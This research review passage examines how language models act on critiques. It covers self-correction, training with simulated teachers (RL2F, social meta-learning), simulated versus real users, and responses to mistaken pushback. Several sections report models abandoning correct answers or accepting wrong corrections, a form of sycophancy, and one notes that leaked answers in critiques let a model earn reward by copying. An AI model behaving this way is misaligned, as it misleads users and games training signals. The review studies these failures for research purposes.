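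A model's uptake of its own critiques is related to its uptake of the best teacher's, but neither predicts the other well. Across the thirteen models on Omni-MATH, the correlation is about 0.56, and even that is probably inflated for two reasons. Both uptake figures subtract the same retry score, so chance errors in that score push them in the same direction. The model is also one of the candidates for best teacher, so the best teacher can never do worse than the model itself.

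Work on code supports the same conclusion. Olausson and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Code Llama repair programs using a stronger model's critiques. On APPS, a set of programming problems, both models did better this way than with their own critiques or by writing new programs from scratch, so they could make repairs that they were unable to suggest themselves.

An outside critic helps most when it knows something the student does not. When Cupiał and colleagues gave the answers to teacher models from the Gemma family, the students' final score on the language puzzles rose from 19.5% to 46.3%. In a separate audit of two task sets, no more than 5% of the teachers' comments revealed the solution. *Seq@K* (2026) found a similar pattern on tasks graded against a list of criteria. Critiques fixed many more failings than independent retries when the critic model could see the criteria, but about as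 many when it could not.

### Why the student matters more than the teacher

Cupiał and colleagues found that gains from feedback depended mostly on which model received it. Depending on the task set, the student's identity accounted for 80% to 96% of the variation in gains across student-teacher pairs, and the teacher's for 1% to 13%. They conclude that the ability to act on feedback is a central bottleneck.

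This is partly because the teacher can only describe the mistake, and the student still has to produce a correct solution. The smallest Llama model solved 0.8% of the grid puzzles even with its best teacher.

But the comparison exaggerates the student's skill at using feedback, because it measures gains over the first attempt rather than over a retry without feedback. A student that improves a lot just by trying again will improve under any teacher, and the analysis attributes that improvement to the student. Teachers still matter a good deal to any one student, since the difference between a student's best and worst teacher on Omni-MATH averaged about 16 points.

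In 30% to 41% of comparisons between two teachers, depending on the task set, the teacher that solved fewer problems on its first attempt got better results from the student. *Generate-Feedback-Refine* (Pan, Phang and colleagues, 2025) varied the strength of the models that wrote, criticised and revised programs, and also found that weaker models sometimes gave feedback as useful as stronger models did. This is encouraging for human critiques, because people will increasingly be correcting models that are better than they are at the task.

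A student's first-attempt score was an equally unreliable guide to how much it would improve. On Codeforces, GPT-OSS-120B solved 68% of the problems at the first attempt and Gemma4 31B solved 58%. After up to ten attempts with feedback, averaged over all teachers, GPT-OSS-120B had solved about 81% and Gemma4 31B had solved about 91%. Retrying without feedback would have taken them to 77.5% and 84.2%, so retrying accounts for most of Gemma's larger gain. But Gemma also benefited more from feedback, which recovered about 44% of the problems it would still have failed after retrying, compared with about 16% for GPT-OSS-120B.

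One explanation is that revising a solution takes different skills from solving a problem. To revise well, a model has to work out what a comment refers to, change that part and keep the rest. Another is that strong and weak models make different kinds of errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models such as GPT-3.5 corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. It proposes that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors, which are harder to fix. If so, a strong model can show low uptake even if it reads critiques well.

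### When the feedback is nearly ideal

A model may do poorly with feedback because the critiques are bad. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang and colleagues tried to rule this out by making the critiques as good as they could. Their critic, GPT-4.1 mini, received the correct answer, the full worked solution where one existed, and all of the solver's earlier attempts. It explained what had gone wrong, and a filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the critique. They tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with and without extended reasoning) on nine task sets, with up to ten rounds.

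The critiques did help. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3%, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points.

Even so, the best solvers scored 15 to 25 points lower on AIME and 3 to 8 points lower on GPQA than they would have if they had acted on all the feedback. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the AIME gap is roughly five to seven problems. On a version of multiplication that applies base-16 rules to ordinary numbers, no solver scored above 20%, though the feedback was also weaker there.

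To find out why problems stayed unsolved, the researchers used another model, o4-mini, to classify the two Claude solvers' remaining failures on four of the task sets. It attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to the solver not using clear and accurate feedback, depending on the solver and the task set. Human annotators agreed with its labels 96% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, ten rounds could be enough to find the answer by elimination, but models often kept returning to the same one or two wrong options.

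The obvious explanations failed:

- Solvers that were more confident in their first answer, as measured by the probability they gave to their own words, were no more resistant to feedback.
- Resistance did not depend on how familiar the subject was, as measured by page views on Wikipedia.
- Problems that needed more reasoning steps did not produce noticeably more resistance.
- The stubborn cases were not simply the hardest questions, since different models got stuck on different ones.

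Making the solvers' answers more random barely helped. Having them generate 25 answers and discard any they had already tried helped more, but the solvers still fell short of the ceiling.

A solver may understand a comment and still repeat its mistake because it copies its earlier attempt, a possibility these tests leave open. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied six small models that operate software by issuing commands. After a command failed and returned an error message, the models issued exactly the same command again in 19% of cases, though none had favoured it beforehand. Most of the effect came from having the failed command available to copy, which outweighed whatever the models took from the error message. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found something similar in small code models. Seeing their own failed program with an uninformative message lowered their scores by 6 to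 7 points at the two smaller sizes, compared with starting afresh. Replacing that message with real test results made no detectable difference. Nobody has shown that copying explains the behaviour of a model as large as Claude 3.7.

A model that learns in training to stop repeating its drafts would do better with any critique or with none, so its retry score and its score on human critiques would both rise.

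### What separate abilities would mean for transfer

Llama 8B and GPT-OSS-120B would need different things from training. Llama 8B acts well on good critiques but writes poor ones, so practice on its own feedback could teach it to find more of its errors. That would raise its retry score and leave less for a person to correct. GPT-OSS-120B gains little from anyone's critiques, so it would have to get better at using them, and rewarding it for right answers may not teach it to do that.

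Tsui's account leads to a similar expectation. If a model can already correct errors in a user's message, and training only teaches it to do the same in its own answers, then it may get better at self-correction without getting better at correcting the user's errors.

None of this settles how training affects the two abilities. They can be separate in an untrained model and still improve together, just as running improves a person's swimming by strengthening the heart. They can also be closely linked across models, perhaps because larger models are better at both, even though a particular kind of training improves only one. Tsui's results show how much can depend on the training. They cover the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, the same model after it was trained to imitate the 5,306 worked examples with corrections, and a version that DeepSeek trained on about 600,000 examples of reasoning.

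| Score, % | Ordinary version | 5,306 examples | 600,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in its own answer, trivial questions | 13.6 | 61.9 | 46.2 |
| Error in its own answer, grade-school maths | 1.9 | 36.3 | 59.9 |
| Error in its own answer, competition maths | 2.0 | 23.2 | 48.9 |
| Error in user's message, trivial questions | 79.7 | 67.8 | 90.6 |
| Error in user's message, grade-school maths | 65.2 | 55.6 | 69.2 |
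| Error in user's message, competition maths | 18.1 | 29.5 | 49.1 |

Both kinds of training made the model much better at correcting errors in its own answers. After the smaller one, the model got worse at correcting errors in the user's message on two of the three sets. DeepSeek's version did better than the ordinary version in the table on all three. That comparison is loose, because DeepSeek started from the raw Llama model and a larger model wrote its training examples. The test also contains no critiques. Still, nobody could have predicted from the ordinary version's scores that one kind of training would improve both abilities while the other would improve self-correction partly at the expense of correcting the user's errors.

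Cupiał and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. They did not train any of their thirteen models and leave open whether their conclusions hold for models trained to use feedback.

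## Does practice with a simulated teacher make a model better at using feedback?

In February 2026, two overlapping teams at Google DeepMind described nearly identical methods for training a model to use feedback. Klissarov and colleagues call theirs reinforcement learning with language feedback (RL2F). Cook, Antognini and colleagues, in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, call theirs social meta-learning, after the way children learn how to learn from other people.

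In both methods, a model practises with a simulated teacher that has private information, such as the answer. The trained models scored higher in conversations with such a teacher, even on subjects they had not practised. But neither team measured how much the models would have improved by retrying without hints, and no person wrote any of the hints.

### How the practice works

The student model attempts a problem, and an automatic checker marks the answer. If the answer is right, the conversation ends and the student gets 1 point. If it is wrong, the teacher reads the attempt alongside the reference solution (or, for a program, the test results) and writes a hint that should not give the answer away. The student then tries again. If it runs out of turns without a right answer, it gets no points.

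Cook and colleagues run eight conversations on each problem and compare their rewards:

A_k = (r_k − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here r_k is the reward for conversation k. Suppose two of the eight conversations reach the right answer and earn 1 point each. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each success and −0.6 for each failure. Training raises the probability of what the student wrote in the successful conversations and lowers it for the failed ones. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the problem, so hints also help by making harder problems solvable. In practice, Cook and colleagues also discount the reward by a factor of 0.7 per turn, so a right answer on the fourth attempt earns about a third as much as one on the first.

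The student earns this reward for reaching the answer, even if it ignores every hint. But the teacher has information the student lacks, so a student that uses the hints should succeed more often. Training on self-critiques doesn't provide this incentive to use feedback.

In one test conversation that Klissarov and colleagues publish, Gemini 2.5 Flash, after RL2F training, worked on a problem from HardMath2, a set of graduate-level applied maths problems. The task was to find how the solution of a wave equation behaves when z, the distance ahead of the wave, is large. The model first answered −1/z. The teacher replied that the model had wrongly assumed the solution must shrink to zero. The model then tried a constant, (√5 − 1)/2. The teacher told it that the solution might not have the form it had assumed, a constant plus a multiple of 1/z. On its third attempt, the model gave the right answer,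 1 + 1/√z.

The untrained Gemini 2.5 Flash also began with −1/z and received a similar first hint. It wrote that it would "stick with my answer" and repeated −1/z. After a second hint, it gave the same answer again without writing out any reasoning. Klissarov and colleagues describe this as a lack of "in-context plasticity", meaning that the model does not change its output in response to new information. The comparison is a little unfair because the second hint was to add a correction to −1/z, which would not have led the untrained model to the right answer.

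In its reasoning on another problem, the trained model calls the teacher "the user". It first judges that its disputed equation "seems correct", then reworks the step and concludes that the user was right. So the model treats the hints as coming from a user, which should help if it later gets feedback from a real one. It also checks the hint before accepting it, though one conversation can't show how often it does so.

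If the teacher gave the answer away, the student could score well by copying. Klissarov and colleagues used a program to search each hint for the solution, and had a language model read the question, solution and hint and judge whether the hint revealed the solution. These checks flagged 0.3% of cases on average. They covered the evaluation of untrained Gemini models and GPT-5, and did not look for hints that merely narrow the options.

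### From mathematics to other subjects

Klissarov and colleagues first trained Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, on Omni-MATH. They compared RL2F with ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts and with training on worked solutions. All three methods improved the first attempt by about the same amount, but the RL2F model's lead grew with each additional turn. Its advantage therefore came from what it did after a mistake.

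They then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on a private set of harder maths problems. With hints from a teacher, it nearly matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, on HardMath2. The table gives its scores, also with hints, on three kinds of task it was not trained on.

| Score with a teacher, % | Gemini 2.5 Flash | After single-attempt training | After RL2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI, grid puzzles | 20.47 | 20.47 | 23.56 |
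| Codeforces, programming contests | 33.33 | 32.77 | 37.03 |
| Linguini, language puzzles | 42.00 | 42.35 | 56.00 |
| Average | 31.93 | 31.86 | 38.86 |

Single-attempt training on the same subject barely changed the average, so extra practice at maths does not explain the gain. About two-thirds of the gain came from Linguini. The other two gains are between 3 and 4 points, and Klissarov and colleagues give no margins of error for them.

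A teacher's private knowledge also seems to matter most on Linguini. Cupiał and colleagues saw a large gain there when teachers had the answers, but a gain of less than 5 points on ARC-AGI. On Codeforces, where the teachers already had test results, adding a reference solution barely helped. If RL2F teaches a model to extract information from hints, its largest gain should come where the hints contain the most information. The results fit this pattern, but three task sets are too few to establish it.

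These gains could also come from the model getting better at retrying. RL2F improved the model's use of the teacher's hints only if its score on retrying without them rose by less than 3.1 points on ARC-AGI, 3.7 on Codeforces and 14 on Linguini. Training can raise a retry score by more than that, as SCoRe did on MATH.

### Ten tasks without a teacher

Klissarov and colleagues also tested the trained Gemini model on ten tasks that take several turns but have no teacher. In Wordle, for example, the only feedback comes from the game.

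| Score | Gemini 2.5 Flash | After single-attempt training | After RL2F | Change with RL2F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Connect Wall | 53.00 | 44.75 | 72.00 | +19.00 |
| Maze navigation | 75.00 | 78.35 | 87.50 | +12.50 |
| Circuit decoding | 17.92 | 31.85 | 26.42 | +8.50 |
| Twenty questions | 91.75 | 91.60 | 95.50 | +3.75 |
| Eliciting user preferences | 29.32 | 27.40 | 32.50 | +3.18 |
| Wordle | 56.72 | 57.42 | 59.03 | +2.31 |
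| Poker | 36.82 | 36.95 | 38.71 | +1.89 |
| Movie recommendations | 69.34 | 68.22 | 69.61 | +0.27 |
| Word chaining | 36.50 | 34.68 | 35.50 | −1.00 |
| Aider code editing | 21.33 | 12.15 | 18.67 | −2.66 |

The mean of these ten scores rose from 48.8 to 53.5. (Klissarov and colleagues print averages of 46.92 and 51.65, which don't match their ten scores, but the gain is almost the same.) Three tasks account for more than four-fifths of the total improvement. On Aider, a code-editing test, the score fell by 2.66 points. Single-attempt training lowered it by more than 9 points, so the maths practice itself may have hurt code editing, and RL2F may have limited the damage.

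Klissarov and colleagues take these results as a sign that learning from language feedback is a general ability. But the model received no critiques in these tasks, so the gains must come from something broader, such as paying attention to earlier turns or abandoning a failed approach. Those habits would also help on a plain retry, so the wider the benefits of RL2F, the more likely it is that the retry score rose along with the score after hints.

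Eliciting preferences and recommending films are the two tasks that most resemble ordinary conversations with users. The model improved by 3.18 points on one of them and hardly at all on the other.

### Longer conversations, stronger teachers and incomplete problems

Cook and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 Omni-MATH problems and varied the conditions more systematically. Training conversations lasted at most four turns, but the trained model kept improving after the fourth turn in tests that lasted up to ten. This is encouraging because untrained models make much of their progress early. In experiments by Cupiał and colleagues, the second attempt alone accounted for 31% to 58% of the total gain over ten attempts, depending on the task.

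A four-turn conversation also gives the student more text to learn from than a single attempt. To make the comparison fairer, Cook and colleagues let a single-attempt model generate 32 answers per problem in training instead of 8. It did about as well as the social meta-learning model on the first turn, then fell behind as the conversation continued. Models trained to imitate the student's side of successful conversations improved much less than those trained with reinforcement learning, and extending those conversations from four turns to ten made little difference.

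An untrained Gemma student did better when a stronger model wrote its hints. But when Cook and colleagues trained students with different teachers and then tested them all with the same one, the choice of training teacher mattered much less. Students could even learn from a copy of themselves that had the answer, so a developer may not need an expert critic for this kind of practice, at least on problems with an answer key.

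The benefit also carried over between subjects. A model trained on maths did better with feedback on programming problems, where the teacher read test results, and a model trained on programming did better with feedback on maths. In the maths-to-code test, the trained models' first attempts were about as good as the base model's, so the gain again appeared only in later turns.

Cook and colleagues also measured the probability the model assigned to the right answer after each hint. In a model trained on successful ten-turn conversations, this probability rose as the hints accumulated, while the base model showed no clear trend. This comes closer to showing that the hints themselves mattered, but the researchers did not repeat the measurement with empty or irrelevant hints, which would have shown whether the content was responsible.

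The most distinctive test uses Lost-in-Conversation, a benchmark that splits each problem into pieces. A simulated "lazy user" reveals one piece per turn, and the model can attempt an answer at any time. The user's messages supply missing facts, whereas the hints in training corrected mistakes on complete problems.

| Mathematics score, % | Base Gemma 3 12B | Single-attempt reinforcement learning | Imitating successful conversations | Social meta-learning |
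|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem at once | 92.0 | 94.4 | 93.2 | 94.1 |
| Problem in pieces | 62.7 | 63.7 | 67.1 | 69.9 |

The margins of error are 1 to 2 points, so the rise from 62.7 to 69.9 is unlikely to be due to chance. It is also too large to come from better maths alone, since single-attempt training produced the highest score on whole problems but barely improved the score on split ones. Splitting a problem still lowered the score by about 24 points after social meta-learning, compared with about 29 before.

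This result matters for human critiques because the simulated user, like many real ones, knows something the model can't infer from the opening message. But the user in this test never comments on the model's work, so the result shows that the model can take in new facts over a conversation, which is only part of using a critique.

Cook and colleagues also trained a version of the model to ask questions. They took conversations in which the student had answered wrongly and replaced its answer on turn t with a question with probability 0.75^t, so questions were most common early on. They let the student see the teacher's private information while writing the questions so that they would be useful. After a further round of reinforcement learning, the model was more than five times as likely as the base model to ask for clarification on the split problems, and it made far fewer premature attempts.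 This training could help with vague human comments such as "this feels off", where asking what the person means may be better than guessing.

Between them, the two teams varied the subject, the student model, the teacher's strength, the length of the conversation and the form of the interaction. Neither tested critiques written by people, even in the appendices. One appendix has more sample conversations, and the other repeats the core experiments with Qwen3 8B.

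The teachers also all worked from privileged information, tried to help and commented only on wrong answers, which is not true of all users. So during practice, a hint always meant that the answer needed to change. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether such training could encourage sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, but leave the question for later research.

### Learning to predict the teacher's critiques

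Practice with an outside teacher can also improve self-correction. In a separate experiment, Klissarov and colleagues trained the student to produce the teacher's hints as well as its own answers. The teacher had seen the solution, but the student had to predict the hints from only the problem and the failed attempt. At test time, the model had no teacher and alternated between critiquing its answer and revising it.

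After training, the model improved far more through self-critique than it had before. It even did better than a model receiving hints from a teacher that had the answer. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that learning from an outside teacher keeps a model from repeatedly reinforcing its own biased feedback.

Let k be the teacher's private information. If the student learns to predict hints as well as possible, the probability it gives to a critique f is

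Q(f | x, y0) = Σ_k P(k | x, y0) × P(f | x, y0, k)

The sum runs over every possible value of the private information, weighted by how likely each is given the task x and the draft y0. A maths problem has only one right answer, so a student that could work it out could in principle write the same critique as the teacher. But if users are evenly split between wanting short and detailed summaries, the best the student can do with a detailed draft is predict "too long" half the time, whatever the actual user wants. So predicting critiques can replace a teacher who has done more of the reasoning, but it can't replace a person with a private preference.

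Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, studied the same idea independently that February. Their student was Llama 3.1 8B, and a much larger model, Qwen3 235B, wrote the critiques. They argue that predicting critiques helps most when success is rare. The untrained student solved only 0.1% of one set of matrix puzzles, so it would be rewarded for a right answer about once in a thousand attempts, but it could learn from a critique after every failure.

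Trained models then critiqued and revised their own work for up to five rounds. On maths, a model rewarded for writing critiques that led to good revisions improved no more over the rounds than a model without that reward. Adding practice at predicting the larger model's critiques produced a clear improvement, though most of the benefit came within a few rounds.

In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied a related method to agents that handle airline bookings and shopping tasks. An expert model reviewed the student model's wrong actions, and the student learned to write both the critique and the corrected action. Students trained this way performed 8% better on average than those that learned only the corrected actions, but here too they practised writing critiques rather than following them.

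### Training on feedback to do without it

Much of the later work in 2026 has a different goal from RL2F. It uses feedback in training to improve the model's first answers when no feedback is available. Song and colleagues state this goal explicitly. In one of their two methods, the student answers, reads a critique and revises, and training then makes the successful revision more likely as a first answer. The other method is the critique prediction described above.

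But they do report second attempts after a critique, so their results are useful here. The table also includes ordinary two-attempt reinforcement learning, the closest equivalent of RL2F. The models tested on MATH500 trained on a separate set of competition problems.

| First attempt → second attempt after a critique, % | Untrained | Two-attempt training | Trained to match revisions | Trained to predict critiques |
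|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles | 5.8 → 11.9 | 35.2 → 63.6 | 80.2 → 89.6 | 88.0 → 91.0 |
| Shortest Path, grid puzzles | 3.4 → 3.4 | 38.4 → 83.6 | 83.0 → 89.2 | 90.5 → 97.6 |
| MATH500, competition maths | 37.6 → 58.3 | 52.3 → 69.2 | 54.8 → 72.5 | 56.7 → 77.1 |

On Shortest Path, the untrained model gained nothing from the critiques, while the model with two-attempt training gained 45 points, the largest gain from critiques in any of these experiments. On MATH500, the same training reduced the gain from 20.7 points to 16.9, though the share of first-attempt failures that the model fixed rose from 33% to 35%. The test puzzles closely resembled the training puzzles, which may explain part of the difference. The two methods designed to improve first attempts left fewer mistakes to correct, so their gains on the puzzles were smaller.

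These figures still do not measure uptake, because Song and colleagues did not give the same models a second attempt without a critique. They did train separate models whose only feedback was whether the previous answer was correct. Those models scored lower on their second attempts, which suggests that the content of the critiques helped.

Some critiques, however, gave away the answer. In one published example, a student solves a problem correctly until the final addition. The critique states the correct final answer, 56,841, and the student's second attempt gives that number. A user might well correct a sum this way, but a model can earn the reward by copying the number, which is much easier than working out how to use a hint.

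Other researchers have trained models on what real people wrote. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used about 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of exchanges between people and chatbots. Their method takes a logged answer and calculates how likely the model finds each word, with and without the user's next message:

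A_i = log P(word i | request, next message, earlier words) − log P(word i | request, earlier words)

Training makes words with positive values more likely and words with negative values less likely. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The chatbot replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. The model gives the extra words a lower probability after reading the complaint, so training discourages them. If the user instead changes the subject, the values are close to zero and the model learns little.

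Training on these conversations raised Qwen3 8B's score from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Both test answers to new requests, not revisions after a complaint. The method relies on the model's existing ability to use a follow-up message and transfers the resulting behaviour to its first answers. The researchers found that it worked best on models that could reliably interpret such messages, but they did not test whether training improved that ability.

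Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether a model could adapt to one person's tastes, using another language model to play the user and judge the answers. For a user who liked concise, casual answers, the updated model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. Even with a real user, this would show that repeated training can teach a model someone's preferences, not that the model can follow a correction within a conversation.

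Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, treat the parts of a user's message separately. Suppose a user corrects a fact, asks for a kitchen analogy and then requests an unrelated poem. The correction applies to any good answer, so the model learns it as default behaviour. The poem request gives no information about the original answer. The analogy suits only some requests, so a second component learns from feedback of that kind. This component reads a new draft and either leaves it alone or writes guidance for a revision, so real users' comments help train the system to correct itself.

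This second component improved one model's IFEval score by 2.4 points while changing only 13% of its answers. When the training left out examples of leaving a draft alone, the score fell from 69.7% to 57.6%. As in the WildChat work, the tests use new requests and do not measure how well the model responds to a user's critique.

Li and colleagues also compared their real feedback with feedback from a simulated user. Another model judged whether each piece was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific and practical enough to act on. The simulated feedback met all these conditions in 97.0% of tasks, and the real feedback in 50.4%. Matching the two sets by type of task narrowed the gap only slightly, to 96.7% against 54.0%. A student that practises with a simulated teacher may therefore get little experience of feedback that fails these conditions, which real users often give.

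A more realistic simulator could help. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) used logs of real conversations to train models to imitate users. At each turn, the simulator produces the user's next message, a private reaction to the assistant, and a rating. Its critiques were more realistic than those of a model only told to act like a user. When used as rewards for training assistants, its ratings performed as well as separate judge models with less than half the computing power.

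Such a simulator might extend RL2F to problems without an answer key. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks would need a more nuanced reward than their checker provides. A simulated user could ask for a shorter answer as a person might, then judge whether the revision was what they wanted.

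## How do human critiques differ from the feedback used in training?

Human critiques can differ from training critiques in style, content or reliability, and each difference can cause a corrector to make different errors. In the invented examples below, the draft gives 4 hours 30 minutes as the travel time for a train that leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:10. The correct time is 3 hours 30 minutes.

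| Kind of shift | Critique in training | Critique from a person |
|---|---|---|
| Style | "The final subtraction is incorrect. The journey takes 3 hours 30 minutes." | "nope, 3.5h" |
| Content | "The final subtraction is incorrect. Count the hours again." | "that can't be right" |
| Reliability | "The journey takes 3 hours 30 minutes." | "The journey takes 2 hours 30 minutes." |

Style covers length, tone and format. Both critiques in the first row give the same correction, so the task is no harder with the short one. But a corrector trained only on full-sentence critiques may still misjudge it. The corrector might reply politely and leave the draft unchanged, or give the remark too much weight.

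Human critiques can differ from training feedback in content. A person may point out where the error is, explain how to fix it, or only express displeasure. "That can't be right" doesn't locate the error, so the corrector has to find it, and training with a helpful teacher may not have improved that skill. Sometimes there is no error to find. "Too fussy" is a matter of taste, and the corrector has to guess what the person would prefer.

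Reliability depends on how often the critic is wrong. The two critiques in the last row look alike, but a corrector that follows the human one will replace one wrong answer with another. If the draft had been right, following that critique would have made it wrong. Terse or vague comments mostly cause a corrector to miss improvements, whereas mistaken comments can leave the answer worse than if nobody had commented.

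The critiques used in training vary in detail. The examples in *Critique-GRPO* (2025) range from the fixed sentence "The generated solution is incorrect" to step-by-step reviews written by a model. A person may therefore give more or less guidance than the critiques the model was trained on.

### How closely simulated critics resemble people

Early evidence suggested that the gap between human and model-written feedback was small. In *MINT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play a user who comments on a model's attempts at reasoning, coding and simulated household tasks. To check these comments, two annotators wrote their own at one point in each of 113 conversations, and two others compared them with GPT-4's. They found GPT-4's comment more helpful in 54.9% of cases, the human one more helpful in 8.8%, and the two equally helpful in the rest. GPT-3.5 solved 32.7% of the tasks after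 a human comment and 33.6% after one from GPT-4.

The annotators, however, were trying to help. They spent an average of 96 seconds per comment and had no stake in the task, unlike a user who wants something done. Similar scores for one model also don't show that a model trained on GPT-4's comments would improve equally with both kinds of comment.

Wang and colleagues also varied the content of GPT-4's comments. Written comments raised GPT-3.5's score by 15.1 points, but a bare "good" or "bad" raised it by only 2.7. Showing GPT-4 the correct solution made its comments more useful for reasoning and code. But on the household tasks, which can be completed in several ways, GPT-3.5 then scored 9 points lower than with no comments. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 kept comparing GPT-3.5's actions with the steps in the solution after GPT-3.5 had already departed from them.

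Later studies compared simulators with larger groups of people and found a wider gap. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and shop tasks, such as booking a flight from New York to Seattle. The customer-service agent was the same throughout, and 31 language models took turns playing the same customers. For each measured habit, the researchers compared the model's rate M with the human rate H:

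Similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

A similarity score of 100 means that the simulator and people showed a behavior at the same rate. Short messages made up 29.0% of people's turns but 1.0% of those from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for a similarity of about 7. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3% of theirs, for a similarity of about 48. An overall index combines similarity scores like these with how well the simulator matched people's success rates and their ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0 on this index, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

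The simulators also behaved differently when things went wrong. An annoyed person might ask "why can't you just waive the fees", but a simulator was more likely to politely try another approach. Simulators tended to give all the relevant details at the start, too. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators, so a developer who tested only on simulators would overestimate how often the agent succeeds with people.

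Models with greater general ability did not reliably score higher as simulators. Zhou and colleagues also tried a prompt that described how real customers behave. It made some of the simulator's habits more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6. However, their participants were acting out written instructions, so they may have behaved differently from customers with real problems.

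Coding and writing show a similar pattern. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on both and found a large gap. Combining simulators with complementary behaviors could begin to narrow it. *SimulatorArena* (2025) instead gave simulators profiles of individual users, which, according to Zhou and colleagues, brought the simulators' evaluations closer to people's.

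Most of these comparisons cover users' messages in general, not just critiques. Li and colleagues looked only at feedback, which is closer to the question here, and found that simulated comments were specific and practical far more often than real ones. Self-written and human-style feedback in HelpSteer3, a collection of people's comments on model answers, also differ in length.

### What models do with a mistaken critique

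Researchers usually test how models handle mistaken critiques by challenging their answers whether or not they are right. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open models multiple-choice questions and then objected to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Qwen3 4B abandoned 13.6% of its right answers but corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

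The overall effect depends on three numbers. Let a be the accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and k the share of right answers that it abandons:

Change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

For Qwen3 4B, the net gain from pushback is 0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6, or about 5.7 points. Pushback helps whenever a is below c / (c + k), which is 76% for this model. When a user objects to every answer, a more accurate model has more correct answers to lose.

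Those results came from replies of up to 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. When Lee limited replies to 96 tokens, the model corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and its accuracy fell slightly. Much of the improvement with longer replies may have come from the extra reasoning rather than the objection, because the model had to give its first answer without any reasoning. Lee did not test whether the model would improve if it reconsidered without an objection.

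A model for chemistry problems did much worse when *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested it at three stages of training. When told that it was wrong, whether or not it was, the model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. A neutral request to review the answer barely changed its accuracy, so the accusation caused the loss. The paper concludes that the model treats criticism as an instruction to change its answer rather than as evidence.

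The question format may explain part of the contrast. With four options, a model that abandons a wrong answer and picks another at random will be right a third of the time. An open-ended chemistry problem has many more possible wrong answers.

Some models recover from persistent false criticism. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini, worked through maths tasks and were told that every answer was wrong. Their scores fell at first, then rose above their starting level. Constant praise helped less, apparently because it made the models too willing to accept their first answers. The models may have detected that the feedback never varied. Errors from a user who is only occasionally wrong would be much harder to detect. The method also used a form of majority voting, which may have protected the models.

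Mistaken critiques can also come with an argument. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) took the critic's words from another model that had answered the same question differently. In one case, a model had misidentified the fallacy in a sarcastic remark. Each challenge was the other model's full reasoning, part of it, its answer alone, or a casual line such as "The answer should be C." The first model had been right in about half of the cases.

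The models were more likely to accept a critique that included detailed reasoning, even when the reasoning led to a wrong answer. Casual remarks persuaded them more than formal critiques did, although the remarks often gave no reasons. A casual style can therefore make a model more likely to accept a short comment, rather than overlook it. The models were also more likely to accept a rival answer when it came from a user than when they compared the two answers side by side, so they can sometimes recognise a bad correction and still accept it.

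*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found something similar with newer models. The most disruptive suggestion was a wrong solution that another model had produced, and two strong models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, became highly vulnerable to it. Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant. A model's ability to solve the exercises was only weakly related to how well it resisted the suggestions.

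### Why a teacher with the answers may teach too much trust

Lee's rule can be adapted to a user who objects only to some answers. Let q be the share of the user's objections that are justified, and suppose that c and k stay the same whichever answers the user picks. Then

Net answers fixed per 100 objections = q × c − (1 − q) × k

with c and k as percentages. The objections help overall when q is greater than k / (c + k). By this measure, Qwen3 4B would benefit from a user who was right only 24% of the time. The chemistry model would need one who was right about 80% of the time.

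A teacher that sees the answer and comments only on wrong attempts has a q of 1, so the second term disappears and training can raise c without a penalty for also raising k. Cook and colleagues' formal description of this kind of practice gives a human user's knowledge the same role as the teacher's answer key. That makes sense when the user knows what they want, but not when they have misremembered a fact.

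Suppose that training raises c from 43% to 70% but also raises k from 14% to 50%. The starting points are roughly Lee's, and the increases are invented. With a perfect teacher, the trained model fixes 70 answers per 100 objections instead of 43. With a user who is right half the time, its net gain per 100 objections falls from 14.5 to 10. The trained model is better only for users who are right more than about 57% of the time, and a test with the original teacher would never show that it is worse for the others.

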